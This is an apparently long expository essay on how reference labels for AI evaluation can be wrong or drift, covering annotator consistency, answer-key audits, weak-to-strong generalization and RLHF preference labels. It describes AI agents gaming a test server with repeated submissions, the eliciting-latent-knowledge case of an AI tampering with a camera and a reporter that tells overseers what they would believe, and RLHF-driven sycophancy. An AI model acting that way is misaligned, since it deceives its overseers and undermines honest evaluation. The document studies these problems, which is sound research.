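Newer studies suggest that consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert repeated the work after gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed fairly similar, but the kappa for the function labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had devised the functions. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), by contrast, an expert in Latin syntax made the same decision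 at least 99% of the time when a phrase recurred weeks or months later. These were stock phrases from medieval documents, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for new sentences.

Experience may also make graders more consistent. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four undergraduates scored the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart, and the instructor was more consistent than any of the undergraduates.

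An annotator's overall strictness can also change over time. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two researchers judge whether uses of "rather than" in scientific papers were annoying. When examples were repeated without the researchers being told, one gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. One researcher found 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set, while the other's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The sets contained different examples, so some of the change may be due to chance.

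The other items in a batch can also affect the label an item gets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators missed more of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rare. In one experiment, when 10% of the items were positive, annotators missed an average of 51.1% of the positive items. Adding annotators did not reduce these misses, because the majority tended to be wrong.

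A changed answer can also be an improvement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated the subjectivity of some texts a second time. Their new scores agreed better with each other (a correlation of 0.678) than with their own earlier scores. The annotators may have come to understand the scale in the same way.

### Criteria that change during grading

People can revise their standards within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the outputs of a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Two began by marking down any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria in this way and also wanted to add criteria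 when they saw new kinds of mistakes.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would end it, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and a new model will produce different outputs. Labels can also stay consistent after a person has changed their mind. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

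The study was small and did not measure how many grades would have changed. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar shifts among experts and lay users, but questions whether people were changing their standards or just responding to the outputs in front of them. Either way, a developer could have people look at a sample of outputs before fixing the criteria, then regrade the sample under the final version.

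### Labels influenced by a model

Annotators may also change their answers after reading a model's output. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each of the 200 answers. Crowdworkers read the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both, then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each answer received five ratings in each condition, for a total of 3,000. For comparison, the study used ratings made without arguments from an earlier study.

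One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument against the right answer, "bedroom", was that people in many households share bedrooms.

The table gives the average change in rating, first for questions about social situations and then for questions of general knowledge.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 / −0.44 | +0.47 / +0.45 |
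| Against the answer | −1.39 / −1.08 | −0.49 / −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 / −0.65 | +0.05 / −0.17 |

Surprisingly, arguments for right answers lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes it seem less certain. Differences between the new raters and those in the earlier study might also explain part of the drop. Comparing only the new ratings avoids that problem, and answers still scored 0.63 to 1.12 points higher with an argument for them than with one against them. On the social questions, right answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 for wrong answers with an argument for them.

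Showing annotators a model's suggestions can make the model seem better even though it hasn't changed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers labeled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of people who worked alone. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

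Agreement with reference labels is good evidence about a model only if the annotators would have chosen the same labels whatever the model's output. Suppose a model matches 50% of the labels that annotators choose without seeing its answers. If the annotators instead see the answers and adopt half of them without thinking, measured agreement rises to 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). For a model that starts at 10%, it would rise to 55%.

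The labels may favour other models too. GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed more with each other (0.62) than either set did with the labels of people working alone, so reference labels influenced by one model would probably also raise the other's score.

Labels influenced by a model can still be more accurate. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators doing routine work often missed about half the cases of a label, and a language model found some of them. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested a vegetarian speaker. The annotators saw the model's output only after making a first judgement. A developer who keeps both judgements can use the first to test models and the second where accuracy matters more than independence. But the first judgement is independent only if annotators don't consult a chatbot themselves. Shvets cites a study in which an estimated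 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks.

### Whether the old or the new label is correct

If rudeness is a fact that labels measure imperfectly, the more accurate labels are correct, whether old or new. Clearer instructions are a reason to prefer the new labels, but if the labelers have since been exposed to a persuasive model, that may be a reason to prefer the old ones. If people's answers just varied from one time to the next, neither set is better and the developer should combine them. If the definition changed, both labels can be true. For example, someone with a blood pressure of 135/85 did not have hypertension under the old guideline but does under the 2017 one.

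If the reference is meant to record people's judgements, both sets of labels can correctly report what particular people thought at the time. Combining them into one soft label makes sense if individuals wavered. But if a forum's members have become less tolerant of swearing, the combined label wouldn't reflect their views in either year.

On the view that explanations should give human reasons, the right reasons depend on when someone made the decision. A blood pressure reading of 135/85 is a reason to diagnose hypertension in the United States today, but it was not in 2016. A reviewer of a 2016 diagnosis should therefore use the old standard.

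Relabelling does not change which explanations count as correct on the two views that judge them by the model's behaviour. If deleting "Did you" from the forum reply lowered the classifier's confidence last year, it will do so now. A faithful explanation of a model trained on the old hypertension labels would still cite the old threshold, which would help a developer see why the model needs retraining.

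### Finding the cause of drift

Dated labels can show whether a change began at the same time as a new guideline, a new group of annotators or the release of a model they might have used, but dates alone can't prove the cause. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.33 lower when their labels were more than a day apart. However, the longer gaps were mostly in later batches, when the annotators were also under more academic pressure.

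Archived instructions let a developer repeat the original task. Together with a fixed set of items, they make it possible to vary one thing at a time:

| Annotators | Instructions | Main source of changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Wavering, or lasting changes in the annotators |
| Original | New | The same, plus the new instructions |
| New | Old | Differences between people |
| New, after seeing model output | Old | The same, plus the model's influence |

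If the original annotators change 6% of labels under the old instructions and 10% under the new ones, the new instructions account for roughly 4 percentage points of the change. A set of 200 items would be too small to detect that difference reliably. Different annotators should label under each version of the instructions, so that nobody remembers their answers from the other version.

The fixed items should be a random sample, because a set of difficult items would exaggerate the drift. Relabelling them before and after a large job can also show whether the work itself has changed the annotators. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses this design.

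A developer who replaces the labels should also rescore the old model. In the opening example, the old classifier agreed with 900 of the old labels but agrees with only 840 of the new ones, so a new classifier that agrees with 870 of the new labels would be an improvement.

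## Models that know more than their annotators

A model's answer can differ from a reference label because the label is wrong. Scoring the model against that label then penalises a correct answer. This rarely matters when the model is much worse than its annotators, but it becomes the main reason for lost points once the model is much better than they are.

### What a flawed reference does to a score

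Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and 90% of its labels are right. A model answers 98% of the items correctly, and its errors are independent of the errors in the labels. The model and the labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884

The model therefore scores 88.4%. Another model that copies all the annotators' labels, including the errors, scores 100%, although it is right on only 90% of the items.

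| Model's true accuracy | Score against the labels | Share of its apparent errors where the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 21% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 98% | 88.4% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

These figures assume that the models' errors are independent of the labels' errors. If so, the test still ranks models correctly, because each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score. The ranking can fail when some models share the labels' errors. A model that gets every correctly labelled item right and copies half of the wrong labels is right 95% of the time and scores 95%, so it outranks the model that is right 98% of the time. On this test, any score above 90% suggests that the model shares some of the labels' errors.

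### Audits of answer keys

To apply this arithmetic, a developer first needs to know how many labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that, across the test sets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Removing or correcting the bad labels did not change how the models ranked. Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected more careful labels for a standard set of photographs. Judged by the new labels, the best models of the time were more accurate than the original labels that researchers were using to score them.

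Recent audits of harder tests have found many more errors. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that people would check the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released a month later, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total.

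Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. For four of these, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions on which automatic graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 143 of these failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. A question from another of the six benchmarks asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying a convention, and the two usual conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

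A faulty question does not show that the model's answer was right. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after an audit because the auditors dropped 86 of the 202 questions. The average number of accepted answers hardly changed, from about 96 of 202 before the audit to 91 of 116 after it. The auditors had looked for faults only among questions that the model always got wrong, so any faulty questions on which it had matched the reference answer stayed in the test.

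The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, is stronger evidence because the physicists reviewed every question regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with the same grader used before and after.

An audit can also identify models that share the errors. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question is suspicious if strong test-takers tend to get it wrong while weak ones get it right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) applied the method to models. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the others. The benchmark's developers had copied some of the wrong labels unchanged from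 older datasets.

One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with contamination, where the model has seen test items during training, or with too much tuning to that benchmark. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong, this difference would give the model a 4-point advantage (0.10 × 40) over similar models.

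### Explanations that beat their reference labels

The same problem affects explanations of what happens inside a model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. Their reference labels were machine-written descriptions from Neuronpedia, based on text that activates each feature. The explainer received the feature itself, as a list of numbers, and had to produce the description.

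Li and colleagues scored the descriptions of held-out features in two ways. An LLM judge rated how similar each description was to the reference label, and simulation scoring measured how well the description predicted the feature's real activations.

| Source of the description | Similarity to the reference label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
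| Llama-3.1-8B, small add-on trained | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all weights trained | 77.1 | 42.7 |

The reference labels score perfectly on similarity by definition, because similarity is measured against them. Descriptions from two explainers trained on those labels predict activations slightly better than the labels do. The lead is only about 2 points, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 on each score, but even a tie would mean that the 24 points the explainers lost on similarity did not make their descriptions worse at predicting activations. The explainer that scores best on similarity is also not the one that scores best on predicting activations.

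Li and colleagues then reviewed 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. Only 27% were real mistakes by the explainer. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5% and mistakes by the judge for 11%. Another 18% involved features that were active too rarely to provide much evidence. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, while the reference label mentioned technical terms about computation.

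The review covered only zero scores, so it could not show how often the explainer got full marks for reproducing a wrong label. An explainer can avoid repeating label errors that follow no pattern, because it has nothing to learn from them. If the model that wrote the labels made a consistent error, such as describing every feature too broadly, the explainer would probably learn to make it too.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

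*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem in which the labels come from people. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it.

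To predict that video, the system has to represent the tampering in some form. Its developers therefore add a component called a reporter, which uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple situations where people can be confident of the answer. A reporter can do well in this training in at least two ways.

- A direct translator takes the system's own account of the situation and puts it in human terms. If the system tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator works out from this whether the diamond is in the vault or in a thief's bag.
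- A human simulator takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In simple situations the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so training cannot distinguish them. But if the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, and we ask whether the diamond is there, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels while the translator matches 990, so training would favour the simulator. More cameras and more attentive annotators would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool the annotators anyway.

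"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers it plausible that the most natural way to answer is to translate what the system already represents, and does not argue that training must produce a human simulator. It looks for a method that would work even in the worst case. Its argument shows that a perfect score against human labels does not tell a developer whether a reporter is translating what the system represents or simulating a human. Whether a human simulator is a failure depends on the question. If a classifier should predict whether readers will find a comment rude, a human simulator is exactly what the developer wants.

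### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Experiments on this problem need cases where researchers know more than the labeller does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, created such cases by letting a weak model stand in for human annotators:

1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
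2. Train a much stronger model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels, to see what it can do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They report how much of the gap the strong model recovers:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. A student that only imitated the weak model would recover none of it.

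On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded confident predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked well in every setting.

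Later theory ties the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result, which it credits to Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on the setting. A student that reproduces the labels exactly has a misfit of zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. A large misfit guarantees improvement only if ε is small, which generally requires that the student can represent the truth. A student must therefore disagree with the labels to improve on them, but disagreement alone doesn't prove that it has improved.

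*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several proposed reasons why a student model improves on its teacher. The student may be able to represent more, the training method may discourage it from fitting every detail, or researchers may stop training before it learns the teacher's errors. If the last reason is right, a developer could lose the benefit by training for longer.

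*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, using preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which recovered 0.97 of it within five days. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, resembles Dawid and Skene's, but it lets the weak teacher's error rates vary with the kind of example and also uses the strong model's own predictions.

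There are reasons to doubt that 0.97 would hold where nobody knows the truth. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the true labels, and some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the best. On mathematics problems, agents found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. When Wen and colleagues tried the method resembling Dawid and Skene's on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Some of the "true" labels in the chat test may also be wrong, since they came from RM-Bench, where Land found at least one plainly wrong answer.

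Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. A future model will probably have a detailed representation of how people behave, whereas their strong models may not have learned how a small model errs. Copying the teacher may therefore be much easier when the teacher is human. Their models had also learned from text in which people performed the same tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

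### Knowledge that people have no labels for

In some cases there is no human label, because nobody has the concept. A feature that represents such a concept would fail any test that compares features with a list of human concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

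They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if it passed two tests. First, another AI system had to become better at choosing AlphaZero's moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept. Second, the direction had to be easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. To check the search method, they amplified directions for concepts that chess players already know, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles involving those concepts.

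In the final test, four grandmasters solved puzzles for three or four of the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each stage had four puzzles per concept, so these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier, so it is only modest evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts.

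Here the model supplies the reference labels, and people are scored against them. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king's defence, which made a later queen sacrifice work. A label based on the grandmaster's first choice would have marked AlphaZero's move as a mistake. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever.

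AlphaZero's moves are a reasonable reference because winning at chess is an independent measure of skill. If a system reliably beats the best players, its choices are generally better than theirs, though it may still be wrong in a given position. Without a record of wins, the same experiment would show only that people can learn to predict the system.

### A verified answer and an understood one

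In mathematics, we can be certain that a model is right without understanding why. If the proof is written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. The recent AI results that Ansari and colleagues cite include a Lean proof by an AI system called Aristotle, which resolved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The result of a computer proof check does not depend on whether any mathematician finds the argument convincing. People have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem and trust the program that checks the steps, but they don't have to follow the proof. If the program accepts a proof, an annotator who judges it wrong is mistaken.

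Mathematicians usually want to learn something from a proof as well as to know that the theorem is true. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Nat Sothanaphan wrote up Aristotle's proof for human readers. A write-up can make an argument easier to follow, but the computer has checked only the Lean version, so a human reader would have to find any mistake in the write-up.

A formal check settles whether a theorem is true, but an explanation of the proof needs a different test, such as whether mathematicians who have read the explanation can prove related results. Neither test shows how an AI system arrived at the proof, so a clear and correct explanation of why the theorem holds could still misdescribe the model's calculations.

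### How thermometers came to correct sensations

People have replaced their own judgements as a reference before, in measuring temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known that the first thermometers were accurate, with no better thermometer to check them against. People first came to place some trust in them because the liquid rose when things felt hotter and fell when they felt colder.

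Later, people used thermometers to correct the same sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives one reading. People had good reason to trust the thermometer, because the water can hardly have two temperatures at once and the instrument otherwise agreed with what they felt. On Chang's account, people developing a new standard begin by respecting the old one and may then use the new one to correct it in part.

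Chang also describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault chose between types of thermometer in the 1840s without knowing the true temperature. Regnault required instruments of the same type to agree with each other even when their construction varied. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed well. This ruled out some of the air thermometer's rivals but did not prove that air thermometers were right.

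A similar argument could justify trusting a model over its annotators. The model would first have to agree with them on clear cases, then give consistent answers where theirs conflict. But a language model, unlike a mercury thermometer, learns from what people write, so its agreement with annotators may come from predicting their judgements, as in Christiano and colleagues' human simulator. Models that learned from similar text can also agree with each other because they share a mistake, so Regnault's test is weaker for them than for instruments that work in different ways.

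### Telling a better model from a mistaken one

On yes-or-no items, either the model or the label is right whenever they disagree, so a developer can find out which is more accurate by settling only the disagreements. In the example at the start of this section, the model and the label would disagree on 116 of every 1,000 items, with the model right on 98 and the label right on 18. The difference of 80 items is the model's 8-point lead in accuracy. But checking only disagreements misses errors that the model and the labels share, and a model that copied every label would produce no disagreements to check. A developer should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which they agree.

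Adjudicators should not know which answer came from the model, since they may defer to it or hold it to a higher standard. Ansari and colleagues' physicists could see the model's responses, which may have made them more likely to fault a reference answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical exam questions, avoided this problem. Its auditor was another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw each question, the choices and the reference answer, but no other model's response. It chose its own answer before judging the reference. The audit mixed questions that models had missed with questions that they had all answered correctly, so the auditor could not assume that a reference answer was wrong. A second reviewer then re-examined every objection, with instructions to defend the reference.

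Of 136 objections, 125 held up under review. Removing those questions raised the score of each of the 12 models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. On 94 questions, at least eight models had agreed on the same answer that was marked wrong. The objection held up for 59 of these, and the reference answer stood for the other 35. For 45 of the 59, the reviewer independently chose the same answer as the models. Strong agreement among models is therefore a good reason to check a label, but it doesn't justify changing the label without checking. The auditor may also share the models' misconceptions, and review by doctors would be a better test of that.

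Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence. One physics question asked for the sum of three factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol worked out the factors correctly but then added up their reciprocals instead. Even blind human adjudicators can go wrong if a model's answer is more persuasive than accurate.

Later outcomes avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a model and a radiologist disagree about a scan, a biopsy or several years of follow-up may show who was right. The prediction must be recorded before the outcome and must not affect it. If doctors act on a model's high-risk warning and keep the patient healthy, the model will look wrong. The number of cases also matters, because a model exactly as good as the radiologist would still be right in at least 60 of 100 disagreements about 3% of the time.

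Formal checks give the most reliable answers, but only for questions that someone can state exactly, such as whether a proof is valid or a chess position is a forced win. For descriptions of a model's features, the nearest equivalent is to test how well the description predicts the model's activations, or to change those activations and observe the effect.

None of these checks can prove that the forum reply is rude, if rudeness depends on how readers take it. A model could still be better than its five annotators' votes at predicting what readers in general would say. To find out, a developer would have to ask several hundred more readers.

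## Preference labels as the reference for reward models

No formal check or later outcome can show which of two chatbot answers is clearer or more considerate. For questions like these, developers train a reward model on people's choices and use its scores to train another model. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

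probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Training minimises the average of −ln(probability of the choice the person made), which makes the observed choices as likely as possible. If 70% of choices favour A, the best fit is a probability of 0.70, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85.

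Two very different groups of 100 annotators would produce this gap.

| | Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70 people always pick A, 30 never do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choices of A | 100 × 0.7 = 70 | 70 × 1 + 30 × 0 = 70 |
| Expected choices of B | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 70 × 0 + 30 × 1 = 30 |
| Fitted gap | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| People who consistently prefer B | 0 | 30 |

The difference between the groups matters once the scores shape another model. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain, developers usually train that model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

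new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β sets how hard the training pushes for high scores. Suppose the model originally gives A and B equally often. With a gap of 0.85, it will give A 70% of the time if β is 1, 93% if β is 3 and 99% if β is 5. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With four attempts, the user would get A 94% of the time.

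If everyone leans towards A, this is probably what they want. But if 30 people always prefer B, they will almost never get it.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on these users' choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out.

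Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of choices go against it, and the reward model scores including it 1.39 lower than leaving it out, because the choices don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are, though it is possible in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences then decide the outcome.

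With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who would choose it over each alternative. If 60 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A, then B's Borda count is 70% and A's is 60%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

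| Answer | Share of choices won against each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to both alternatives. B may be a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B. The 60 people who prefer A could also give A the highest score by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%.

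### Keeping the differences between people

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some choices favored the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they trained reward models on both kinds of choice together, without marking which was which, the answers themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness choices alone and 77% for the harmlessness choices alone. The method had detected, through this lower percentage, that the combined data lacked information relevant to the choices.

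An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range instead reduced this to 13% in the better version, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method works well for harmful answers, but it would also penalize the Pell Grant information, because students disagree about its value.

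Other methods try to model each person's preferences separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each annotator a reward model built as a weighted mix of shared components. These reward models represent potential jury members, so someone has to choose the jury. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices.

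*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed group, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. Another option is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which people with stronger preferences tend to choose faster. If annotators split 70 to 30, quick choices would suggest that both sides hold firm views, while slow ones would suggest that everyone is wavering. The method assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before they choose, so a slow reader could look undecided.

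### When a preference is wrong

People sometimes choose an answer because they believe what it says, and that choice is mistaken if the answer is false. A choice based only on taste, such as preferring short answers, can't be mistaken in this way. A developer may also want to know what people would choose after reflection, and their first choice may predict that badly.

| What the choice is taken to express | When the label is wrong | How to check |
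|---|---|---|
| A taste | The person has no such preference, or clicked the wrong button | Ask again later, with the answers in a different order |
| A judgement about facts | The facts are otherwise | Consult a source or run a test |
| A prediction of the person's choice after reflection | The person would choose differently after reflection | Give them time and evidence, then ask again |

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why designers should follow annotators' choices. If annotators only stand in for the designers, the designers can overrule any choice they disagree with. If annotators provide evidence about facts or about a community's opinions, the designers should take that evidence into account even when they disagree. If annotators have authority, as a representative group, to decide how the system behaves, the designers have a reason to comply even with decisions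 they think are mistaken. Coyne recommends collecting judgements about different qualities separately. Designers could then ask experts about accuracy and a representative sample about offensiveness.

Even a label meant to record a taste can fail, because people answer questions on which they have no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests were worded differently but meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

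Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on some of this variation, because someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. The greeting is different because there is probably no preference to learn. Carelessness might explain some of the inconsistency, though they report that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, but nobody has yet shown that removing them would produce a better reward model.

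People may also be unreliable at explaining their own choices. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 participants chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time. This shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a considered preference. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, since participants could no longer see both answers and may have forgotten which they had picked.

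### What raters reward

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tested whether people's approval tracks the truth. The models they used are now far out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 and another mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously. They checked a sample of these answers and found that crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. Assertiveness correlated with overall ratings at 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers sound more assertive.

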